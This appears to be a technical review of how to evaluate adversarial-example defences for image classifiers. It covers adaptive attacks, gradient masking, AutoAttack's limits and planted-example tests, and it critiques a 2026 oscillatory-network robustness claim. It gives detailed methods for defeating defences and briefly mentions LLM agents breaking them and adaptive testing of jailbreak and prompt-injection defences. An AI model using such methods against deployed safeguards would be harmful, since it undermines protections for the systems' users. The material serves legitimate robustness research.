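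If a model is random, counting every image on which at least one attack succeeds can overstate how well the attacks work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that got unmodified test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws. If a model errs on an image 5% of the time and an evaluator tries 50 useless attacks once each, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the strongest attack for each image on one set of draws and measuring its success on a new set.

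### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to see whether those tests were good enough. Ten of the papers included an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences with stronger attacks that used only techniques already well known.

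The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of them, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last two rows show versions of one defence, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images.

| Defence | How it works | Original evaluation | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many two-way classifiers jointly spell out a class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |
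| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors plus a classifier | The predicted class's detector checks the answer | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors alone | The class with the highest detector score wins | 55% | 37% |

Some of these models kept substantial accuracy, but that does not support the claims about their mechanisms. The model behind mixup inference had already received a form of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the blending, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net scored 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same network at least 40%. Tramèr and colleagues do not dismiss the ideas entirely. They found, for example, that training on damaged images made ME-Net's classifier slightly robust, even without the deletion and reconstruction.

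The problem seems to extend beyond images. In a similar study, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues wrote adaptive attacks for seven popular defences of graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. Most of the defended networks were little or no more robust than an undefended one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) likewise argues for adaptive testing of language models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

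### How adaptive evaluations went wrong

Many developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without asking what their own defence changed. ME-Net's developers reasonably used BPDA to handle the defence's non-differentiable reconstruction, but at each attack step they computed the gradient for only one random choice of deleted pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 choices reduced the accuracy under attack of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

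Mixup inference was originally tested with an adaptive attack that ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, although each run was ineffective against the random blending of images. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the model's outputs over the blended images at every step, so each step followed a steadier gradient. The original results had already suggested that the adaptive attack was weak, because on an adversarially trained model it did hardly better than an attack that ignored the defence.

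Another common fault is a loss that can rise without bringing the attack closer to success, which Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss. For example, the detector-only version of asymmetrical training has one detector per class and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but that doesn't bring the attack closer to success if the correct class's score rises just as much.

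| | Dog | Cat | Model's answer | Developers' loss | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4 | 1 | Dog | 1 | −3 |
| Perturbation A | 7 | 6 | Dog | 6 | −1 |
| Perturbation B | 2 | 3 | Cat | 3 | 1 |

The developers' loss rates A, which fails, as better than B, which succeeds, so even a perfect search could return the wrong perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class and raised its score relative to the highest other score. Once the target was ahead, they focused only on raising its score so that the system wouldn't reject the image. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result.

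Attacks that target a component are especially prone to inconsistent losses. For example, an attack can send an image to a different expert, or greatly change a recurrent state, without causing a wrong answer. Adding the output loss to the component loss helps, but the two may then compete, as they did in Fu and colleagues' attack on transformers.

Adding more terms to the attack's loss makes the problem worse. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" tested its detector with a loss that combined four terms without tuning their weights. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues evaded both checks without a combined loss. They made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks.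 Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

Numerical problems can make a suitable loss useless. The implementation of the error-correcting codes defense applied a squashing function, a logarithm, a softmax and then another logarithm, which made the gradient unstable. Its developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, even though an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey. They took the decline in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. Removing the unnecessary functions and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20% at the ordinary perturbation budget. Targeting each wrong class in turn, restarting five times and keeping any success along the way brought it below 5%.

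A suitable attack can also fail because it is implemented badly. One of the thirteen defences detects attacks on speech recognition by checking that the first half of a recording is transcribed the same way alone as it is within the full recording. The defence's developers described an attack that seemed suitable, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. Tramèr and colleagues implemented nearly the same idea and always succeeded. The largest change their attack made to a recording had a median of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the detector.

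### Simple losses aimed at the weakest part

Tramèr and colleagues began each case by reading the paper and the code for reasons the original attack might have failed. They then wrote the simplest loss that addressed the suspected reason, ran the attack, examined how the loss behaved, and revised it. They added complexity only when a simpler attack failed, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail.

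Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a generative classifier shows how much this can simplify a problem. For each class, the classifier draws ten random codes, reconstructs the image from each, and combines four quantities into a score. They compared the four quantities across classes and found that only one, the error in predicting the label, varied enough to affect the classification. They then ran PGD on that quantity alone, averaged over 100 random codes, and reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

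They later found an even simpler attack that always succeeded against the CIFAR-10 version, which first passes the image through an ordinary network to extract features. They took a clean image from another class and changed the attacked image until its features matched those of the clean one. Every later stage, including a detector for unusual outputs, then processed the attacked image like the clean one.

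Matching features in this way could help with other unusual designs. For a capsule network, the attacker could make the votes resemble those of a clean image from another class, without having to work out how the routing will weigh them. The attacker would still need to test the result on the original network, since an imperfect match might no longer change the classification after routing.

An attack that doesn't follow these principles can still refute a robustness claim if it succeeds. A defence called EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent with a majority vote, and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. If the attack had failed, they would have needed a better loss before drawing any conclusion.

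### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist of common mistakes, grouped by how serious they are and how many evaluations they affect. Many of its items cover the threat model, clean accuracy and the warning signs of masking. Several others bear directly on whether an adaptive attack was good enough:

- Attack the full model, including every preprocessing step and detector.
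- Don't rely only on the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to resist that one attack.
- Use attacks that differ in method. BIM and PGD are nearly identical apart from the starting point, so running both adds little.
- Try a gradient-free attack, and one that sees only the model's final label. The second is slow, but masking has fewer ways to interfere with it.
- For transfer attacks, use a substitute model as similar as possible to the real one, and make examples that fool it with high confidence.
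- Report every setting, and release the code and the trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the defences in their 2018 survey than attacking them.

The checklist also recommends control experiments, which are particularly useful for unusual mechanisms. If a model is random, evaluators can fix its random numbers and check that the attack succeeds. If it doesn't, randomness isn't the only obstacle. If a model has a non-differentiable component, evaluators can add that component to an undefended model and attack the combination. They can also remove the mechanism altogether and attack the ordinary, undefended network that remains. If the attack fails there, the attack is faulty.

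Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to use the list as a pass/fail test, because an ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all.

### AutoAttack as a baseline

AutoAttack removes many of the choices that evaluators get wrong. A low score under it is good evidence of weakness, but a high score is much less informative. Tramèr and colleagues compared their results with those of AutoAttack's developers on four defences that both groups had tested. The attacks by Tramèr's group completely broke two models that AutoAttack only partly defeated. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many systems, such as those that reject suspicious images.

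Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a more extreme failure. They placed a small image-denoising network, called a front end, before an ordinary classifier. They left the classifier unchanged and trained the front end adversarially, with a tiny learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly altered the images.

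The gradient was almost useless to an attacker, although nothing in this design suggests gradient masking. Every operation is differentiable, and the front end has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients get through. With a ResNet-18 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 91% on clean images, 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts, and 0% under BPDA, which ignored the front end when computing the gradient.

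Square Attack also broke this model, reducing its accuracy to 1%, so the complete AutoAttack would have shown that the model was not robust. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models into a system that used one at random each time it ran. The table shows results for models whose classifiers were adversarially trained at 2/255. They were tested at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the last column, the attacker ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends, then tried the resulting images on the full system.

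| System | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Attack without front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The random system appears to lose fewer than four points of accuracy under AutoAttack, but its true robust accuracy is at most 18.2%. Part of that remaining accuracy comes from adversarial training. Without it, the best random system on CIFAR-10 scored about 96% on clean images, 74% under AutoAttack and 5% under BPDA. The best score then on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was 71.1%.

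Masking blocked the gradient attacks, and the random choice of model blocked Square Attack. When the model changes between queries, an attacker using Square Attack can't easily tell whether a change to the image helped. Random systems can therefore defeat Square Attack even when nothing masks the gradient. With a random choice among three ordinary ResNet-18s without front ends, accuracy was 76% under Square Attack and 2% under PGD.

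This combination also removes a warning sign of gradient masking. Square Attack did far better than the gradient attacks on the single model, but all the attacks failed on the random system, so the results were consistent and looked more trustworthy. Boytsov and colleagues could still detect the masking by raising the perturbation budget, because accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the entire image.

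Users of AutoAttack could easily miss this. When the software detects a random model, it prints a warning and suggests the rand version, which contains only APGD with EoT. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to it and still got 90.8%.

Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built a random system from three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. PGD without EoT left it with 64% accuracy. AutoAttack left it with 29%, close to the 30% average when PGD attacked the three networks separately. Averaging gradients with EoT was enough there because each network's gradient was informative. It doesn't help when every gradient is misleading, since the average is misleading too.

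### Testing the attack on planted examples

Evaluators often can't tell whether an attack missed adversarial examples, because they don't know which images have any. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that alters the model so that every tested image has at least one. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

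Their binarization test applies to a network with a feature extractor $f^*$, which is everything except the last layer, followed by a linear layer that turns the features into class scores. For each test image $x_c$, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw random inner points close to the image and random boundary points at the full distance ε:
$$\mathcal X_{\text{inner}}=\{x: d(x_c,x)<\xi\varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal X_{\text{boundary}}=\{x: d(x_c,x)=\varepsilon\}$$
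The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the gap between the two groups. A smaller ξ makes them easier to tell apart.
2. Run all these points and the clean image through $f^*$ to get their features.
3. Train a new linear layer g to answer 0 for the clean image and the inner points, and 1 for the boundary points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale g so that its scores cover the same range as the original model's, because very large or small scores can make an attack fail.
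5. Run the original attack on the new classifier $h(x)=g(f^*(x))$, starting from the clean image. The attack succeeds if it finds any point within ε that gets the answer 1.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries.

The boundary points are within the budget, and h classifies them differently from the clean image, so they are adversarial examples for h. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds one. The random search measures how hard the test was.

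Suppose an evaluator can build the new classifier for 90 of 100 images. The attack succeeds on 45 of those 90, for a test score of 50%, and random search succeeds on 5. All 90 images have adversarial examples, so the attack failed to find one for half of them. If random search had succeeded on 85 images, even a high score for the attack would have meant little.

A test score can't be used to correct the original measurement, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than the original model's own. For example, a 50% score does not mean that the original attack missed half of the vulnerable images.

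Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, a different set from the thirteen in the 2020 study. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Earlier attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and they broke the other two after finding serious problems in the evaluations. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues describe all thirteen original evaluations as weak, so the two that passed show that an attack can pass the test and still be inadequate.

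For a system with a detector, the detector must also accept the boundary points, which guarantees that undetected adversarial examples exist. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because the detector was tuned for the original task and may reject few images in the new one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An adequate attack must pass both tests, so it must be able to control the detector's decision in either direction.

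The test is better suited to mechanisms inside the feature extractor, where spiking neurons, expert routers and equilibrium solvers usually lie. These remain in place when the evaluator replaces the last layer, so an attack on the altered model still has to deal with them. A capsule network with dynamic routing has no linear last layer, because it classifies by the lengths of its class capsules. Attaching a linear layer before the routing would remove the mechanism under test. The evaluator would instead have to train two new class capsules on the inner and boundary points and keep the routing between them and the lower capsules.

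Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that models with other kinds of output need a modified test, and that a suitable version may be difficult or impossible to design for some generative classifiers. They expect developers of exceptionally novel architectures to design their own tests. Randomized models also need extra care because their features change from run to run, so a boundary point might be classified as 1 on one run and 0 on the next. If an attack misses the planted examples, the evaluator should check that those examples work across many fresh random draws before concluding that the attack is at fault.

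Unlike Pintor and colleagues' indicators, the binarization test establishes that an adversarial example exists. It also works with any attack, including black-box attacks. However, it does not show why an attack missed the example, so the indicators are still useful for finding the cause.

### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues state that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They support this with an informal principle that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A fixed tool will therefore always miss some weak defences, and developers who test against it may, intentionally or not, build weak models that pass.

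In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts build adaptive attacks largely from reusable parts. They defined a collection of these parts and wrote a program that searches for a good combination for each model. In tests on 24 defences, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and was about as strong or slightly stronger for the other 14.

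Yao and colleagues showed that a program can adapt an attack to a model without a person doing it by hand. Their results don't refute the informal principle, because the program can combine only the parts that its designers supplied. A capsule network might require an attack on the votes before routing, and the program would never try this if its parts couldn't express it. An attack can also beat AutoAttack and still miss many of the adversarial examples that exist.

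A language model that reads papers and writes code can build attacks without being limited to a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can break defences unaided. The model receives a defence's paper and code and must produce adversarial images. The benchmark scores these automatically by running the defence on them.

The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, taken from 46 papers. Its creators began with more than 600,000 preprints and narrowed them down to 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, but most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course, with short code written to be easy to analyse.

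An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty may have been in getting the real code to work rather than in understanding the defence, because the code was often messy and poorly documented. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving the agents those attack papers did not improve their success much, so recall probably doesn't explain the results.

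These figures describe agents from early 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the figures are a poor estimate of what an agent could do now, although *Auto-ART* still cited them in 2026. *Auto-ART* also presents a testing toolkit and reports that its screening step was right in 92% of the cases it flagged for gradient masking. That percentage doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed, which an evaluator most needs to know before trusting the screening when it flags nothing.

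The disagreement matters less when an automated attack succeeds, because a valid adversarial example refutes a robustness claim whether a person or a program found it. If the program finds nothing, the evaluator still has to decide whether the search was adequate. Automation therefore helps evaluators refute claims and try many variations with little effort, but it doesn't yet replace the judgement needed to support a claim.

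### Grading an evaluation and deciding when to stop

The grades below are based on these recommendations and on the failures of particular designs. They are a guide to judgement, and a serious fault can outweigh several good features.

An evaluation is inadequate if any of these is true:

- It uses only standard attacks, or only the attack that the developers used in training.
- The attack omits part of the decision rule, or ignores randomness that affects the answer.
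- The loss can reach its best value without causing a mistake, and nobody has tried another.
- A sign of gradient masking remains unexplained.
- Accuracy is still falling as the number of steps or restarts increases.

It is acceptable if it has none of those faults and also meets these conditions:

- At least one attack targets the component that supposedly provides the robustness, and the evaluator judges it by the complete model's final answer.
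- The set of attacks includes a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack from a similar model without the mechanism.
- An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack.
- The comparison model faces attacks of similar strength.

It is strong if it meets those conditions and adds most of the following:

- The attack finds planted adversarial examples much more often than random search does.
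- The same attack defeats an undefended version of the model and a similar defence already known to be weak.
- Experiments that remove one component at a time show where the robustness comes from.
- The code and trained model are public, and researchers who did not develop the model have tried to break it.

An evaluator trying to refute a claim can stop once an attack within the budget contradicts it, even if the model keeps much of its accuracy.

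Supporting a claim takes longer. It isn't enough that an attack has stopped improving, since PGD can stay stuck at the same point however long it runs. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking asymmetrical training when one version still had 11% accuracy and the other 37%, and they gave several reasons. The defence was simple and gave no reason to suspect masking. Its detectors behaved like those of other robust models, in that raising a detector's score without limit produced recognisable images of its class. Their attacks were also simple, which made mistakes less likely. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

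They stopped improving their attack on ME-Net for a different reason. After reducing the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 15%, they attacked its classifier alone, without the random deletion and reconstruction, and could not get accuracy below 10%. This suggested that a better attack on the full system would gain little. An evaluator who has no such explanation for the remaining accuracy should treat it as an upper bound on robust accuracy and the claim of robustness as unresolved.

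## A recent claim checked step by step: oscillatory networks

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported that an image classifier built from oscillatory neurons achieved 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They cite two leading adversarially trained models that scored 73.71% and 75.28% under the standard version of AutoAttack, and estimate that training the first took 358 times as much computation as training their own. No independent evaluation appears to have been published by early October 2026, so the evidence comes from the developers' own tests and from earlier work on the same kind of neuron.

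### How an oscillatory neuron works

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* adapts a model from physics that describes how coupled oscillators fall into step. Each neuron is a vector $x_i$ with N entries and a length of exactly 1, so it stores information only in its direction. When N is 2, it resembles the hand of a clock. An image passes through a layer of these neurons as follows:

1. A convolution turns the image into a stimulus $c_i$ for each oscillator. The oscillators themselves start in random directions.
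2. Each oscillator adds up the pull from its stimulus and its neighbours, using learned coupling weights $J_{ij}$:
$$y_i = c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j$$
3. The oscillator turns towards that pull. The learned matrix $\Omega_i$ also makes it rotate at its own rate, and γ sets the size of the step:
$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{normalize}\Big(x_i + \gamma\big[\Omega_i x_i + y_i - (y_i\cdot x_i)\,x_i\big]\Big)$$
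4. After T such updates, a readout computes weighted sums of the oscillators and measures their lengths. Vectors that agree give a long sum, and vectors that disagree cancel. These lengths produce the stimulus for the next layer.

The subtraction in step 3, called the projection, removes the part of the pull that lies along the oscillator's current direction and leaves only the sideways part. Suppose an oscillator points along (1, 0), the pull is (1, 1), γ is 0.5, and the oscillator has no rotation of its own. The sideways part is (0, 1), so the new direction is (1, 0.5) before normalization. The oscillator has turned about 27° towards the pull, which lies at 45°.

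### The claim and its explanation

Habibi and colleagues call their method Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). They first train an oscillatory network without labels using X-PhiNet, which teaches the network to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from another copy. They then train it to classify. The default network has three layers with three updates each, and N is 2.

The threat model is white-box with a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack-rand with 20 EoT samples per gradient, OPL scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained models, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81%.

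They argue that the oscillators and the pretraining contribute in different ways. Coupling lets neighbouring oscillators pull a disturbed one back into line, and predictive pretraining favours representations that stay stable when the image changes. Their CIFAR-10 comparison fits this account:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack-rand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
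| Oscillatory network | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillatory network with predictive pretraining (OPL) | 86.81% | 76.63% |

X-PhiNet isn't essential, since another predictive method, SimSiam, gave 74.80%.

The 2024 paper had already tested two simpler explanations. A network that repeated ordinary convolutions instead of oscillator updates scored 0% under attack, so repetition alone isn't enough. ResNets trained on noisy images had clean accuracy close to the oscillatory network's 84.6%, but they scored 22.3% and 25.5% under attack, while the oscillatory network scored 64.9%. Lower clean accuracy and tolerance of noise therefore don't explain the whole difference. But all these comparisons are with networks that have ordinary gradients, so they can't show whether the oscillators resist adversarial changes or only make them harder to find.

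### Noise from the random start

The gradient changes from run to run because the oscillators start in random directions. Averaging the gradient over K independent draws reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{K}$ of its single-draw size, so 20 draws still leave about 22% of it.

Whether 22% is too much depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1, and each draw has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 20 draws then gives the right sign about 67% of the time, compared with 99% for 500 draws. With 20 draws, many of PGD's moves would be wrong. Habibi and colleagues don't report how the result changes with the number of draws.

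They do report how PGD improves with more steps, using five draws per gradient and five restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100. They take the steady decline as a sign that the gradients are informative. The decline does rule out gradients with no useful information, and the shrinking improvements suggest that running the same attack for longer would gain little. But an attack can also level off because its gradients are too noisy or misleading for it to improve further.

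A version of OPL with a fixed starting state is better evidence that noise isn't the main obstacle. Its gradient has no random noise, so randomness can't have protected it, but it still scored 76.81%, almost the same as the random version. The nine oscillator updates remain, however, and could distort the gradient by themselves.

The attack on the fixed version also appears to have been AutoAttack-rand, even though the full AutoAttack can be run on a deterministic model.

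### A transfer attack beats the white-box attacks

Habibi and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use OPL's gradient. For the transfer attack, they ran 100 steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on OPL.

| Attack on OPL | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack-rand | 76.63% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% | 82.11% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% | – |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 70.59% | 78.52% |

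They point out that Square Attack did less damage than AutoAttack-rand, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the same check to its own defence. But the transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attacks under both norms, which is a warning sign of masking.

Square Attack's failure is also weak evidence, because OPL's randomness may have blocked the attack, as randomness did in the system that Boytsov and colleagues built.

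Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the transfer result. They write that AutoAttack-rand shouldn't be read as the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce robust accuracy further. Yet their headline figure is still 76.63%, although their own experiments show that robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack could lower that bound further.

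The lower bound on the attacker's success also weakens the case for pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack-rand by 11.65 points, but accuracy under the transfer attack by only 3.54 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Clean accuracy rose by 1.82 points. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from gradients that are harder for an attacker to use. The oscillatory network without pretraining doesn't show this warning sign, since the white-box attack lowered its accuracy further (to 64.98%) than the transfer attack did (to 67.05%).

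### Why do two dimensions work and four fail?

In the strangest result, raising N, the number of entries in each oscillator's vector, from 2 to 4 increased clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03%. The 2024 paper reports the same pattern in a network that combined convolution and attention, where robust accuracy fell from 51.56% to 0%.

AutoAttack-rand succeeds against the four-dimensional network, which has random starting states and nine oscillator updates, so the attack can evidently work despite both. This rules out some problems with the evaluation and shows that oscillators don't make a network robust in general.

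Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features can't follow the attacker's gradient, while in four dimensions a perturbation can avoid the coupling. They say they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. Alternatively, two dimensions may produce a gradient that attacks can't follow. Both explanations predict high accuracy at N = 2 and a collapse at N = 4, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

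Two observations from the 2024 paper make the second explanation worth testing. Its pictures of two-dimensional oscillators show noisy states that fluctuate from one update to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a tight consensus. Removing the projection raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.9% but cut robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%, even though the oscillators were still coupled and two-dimensional.

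A little arithmetic suggests how the projection could interfere with an attack. Consider one oscillator that is slightly out of line with a constant pull y, and ignore its own rotation. If e is the angle between them, one update changes it to approximately

$$e' \approx (1-\gamma\|y\|)\,e \;\text{ with the projection}, \qquad e' \approx \frac{e}{1+\gamma\|y\|} \;\text{ without it.}$$

The oscillator always settles without the projection, but with it the oscillator overshoots when γ‖y‖ is above 1, and the error grows when γ‖y‖ is above 2. For example, when γ‖y‖ is 4, an error of 1° becomes about 3° on the other side with the projection and shrinks to 0.2° without it. Repeated overshoots can make the gradient large and erratic, so that a small change to the image can reverse its sign.

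This is only a hypothesis. The network learns γ, and neither paper reports the size of γ‖y‖ after training. The same arithmetic also applies when N is 4, so something else must explain why the larger dimension behaves differently. The idea that steep gradients can protect a network does have a precedent in *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022), which argues that its spiking neurons resist attacks because their gradients are very steep.

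Increasing the updates per layer from three to five lowered clean accuracy to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%, although the extra updates should give the oscillators more time to correct a disturbance. Robust accuracy also fell as a share of clean accuracy, from 88% to 83%.

Two more runs by Habibi and colleagues have identical listed settings, with N at 2, yet one scored 75.85% under attack and the other 30.13%. The scores of the five models behind the headline result had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points. An unlisted setting or a typing error could explain the discrepancy, or training may sometimes produce a network whose gradient the attack can follow.

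### What happened to the defence it claims to beat

Habibi and colleagues compare OPL with other randomised defences and claim a lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure, which they quote at 71.29%. But OPL's own transfer result is 70.59%, which is lower than that DiffPure figure. Later attacks have also shown that 71.29% is far too high for DiffPure.

DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate pictures. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image.

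Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found that earlier attacks had computed DiffPure's gradient incorrectly. Some approximated the long denoising process, and some called the diffusion model at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. Many averaged too few random draws. Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and ran the attack again on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

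| What counts as a successful attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One cleaning of the attacked image gives a wrong answer | 48.05% |
| Any of 20 cleanings of the final image gives a wrong answer | 30.86% |
| Any of 10 cleanings gives a wrong answer, checked at every attack step | 17.19% |
| The majority vote of 10 cleanings is wrong | 39.45% |

The first row keeps the scoring that earlier evaluations used, so the drop there comes mainly from the gradient. The second and third rows describe an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Such scoring can mistake a model's ordinary errors for successful attacks, but that explains little of the 17.19%, because DiffPure still scored 89.06% on clean images under the same ten-try rule. With 256 images, the margin of error is up to about six points. (Another attack brought the majority vote down to about 3%, but it limited how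 different the image looked instead of using an ε budget, so it belongs to another threat model.)

Replacing DiffPure's 71.29% with 48.05% would make OPL's lead look larger, but only because DiffPure has faced a much stronger attack. Like OPL, DiffPure scored high under AutoAttack with EoT, and its score fell 23 points under the stronger attack with the same budget and scoring.

Some of the faults found in DiffPure's evaluation are unlikely to affect OPL, because an attacker can differentiate through the nine oscillator updates directly instead of approximating them. Using too few random draws could still be a problem; Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 for CIFAR-10. An OPL user who lets people resubmit an image would also need to know how often at least one random start gives the wrong answer.

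### Tests that could settle the question

This evaluation is still inadequate by the grading criteria, because the transfer result remains unexplained and no attack targets the oscillators. The claim that OPL's design makes it robust is therefore unresolved, though OPL isn't necessarily weak. No published attack has taken it below 70.59%, while ordinary networks without adversarial training usually fall to about zero at this budget.

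Habibi and colleagues report none of the following tests, which are proposals:

- Run the full AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 transfer attack on the version with a fixed starting state. Square Attack would then get consistent answers. If it or the transfer attack beats the gradient attacks, randomness can't be the reason.
- Fix the starting state of the random version, attack it, and test the images on the same start. This gives the attacker more knowledge than the threat model allows, so the result is a diagnosis and not a score. If accuracy collapses, noise was protecting the model, and the evaluator should return to random starts with many more draws.
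- Repeat the main attack with 100 and 500 draws. At several images, compute two separate 20-draw averages and count how often their signs agree. Agreement close to 50% would mean that the gradient was almost all noise.
- Transfer attacks from close relatives of OPL. The four-dimensional version has nearly the same design and a usable gradient, so it should be a better source than a ResNet-50. The two-dimensional run that scored 30.13% might be better still.
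- Run the real updates forwards, but compute the gradient with a smaller γ or without the projection. This form of BPDA would test whether overshooting is what misleads the attack.
- Aim the loss at the oscillators' intermediate states, as Yang and colleagues did with the solver states of equilibrium models.

For the last test, the attacker could choose a clean image x′ from another class and make the attacked image produce similar readouts. If $C^{(l)}$ is the readout of layer l and $X_0$ is the random starting state, the attacker would solve

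$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{X_0}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\big\|C^{(l)}(x+\delta,\,X_0)-C^{(l)}(x',\,X_0)\big\|_2^2$$

The loss uses readouts instead of the oscillators' directions because the readout is designed to ignore any rotation shared by all the oscillators. An attack on the directions could turn every oscillator by the same angle, greatly changing the internal state without changing the answer. Both images use the same $X_0$ in each draw so that differences between random starts don't hide the difference between the images. The evaluator would then run each attacked image through the complete network with fresh random starts.

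These tests wouldn't need a large laboratory. Habibi and colleagues have released their training and evaluation code, and they ran every experiment on a single graphics card.
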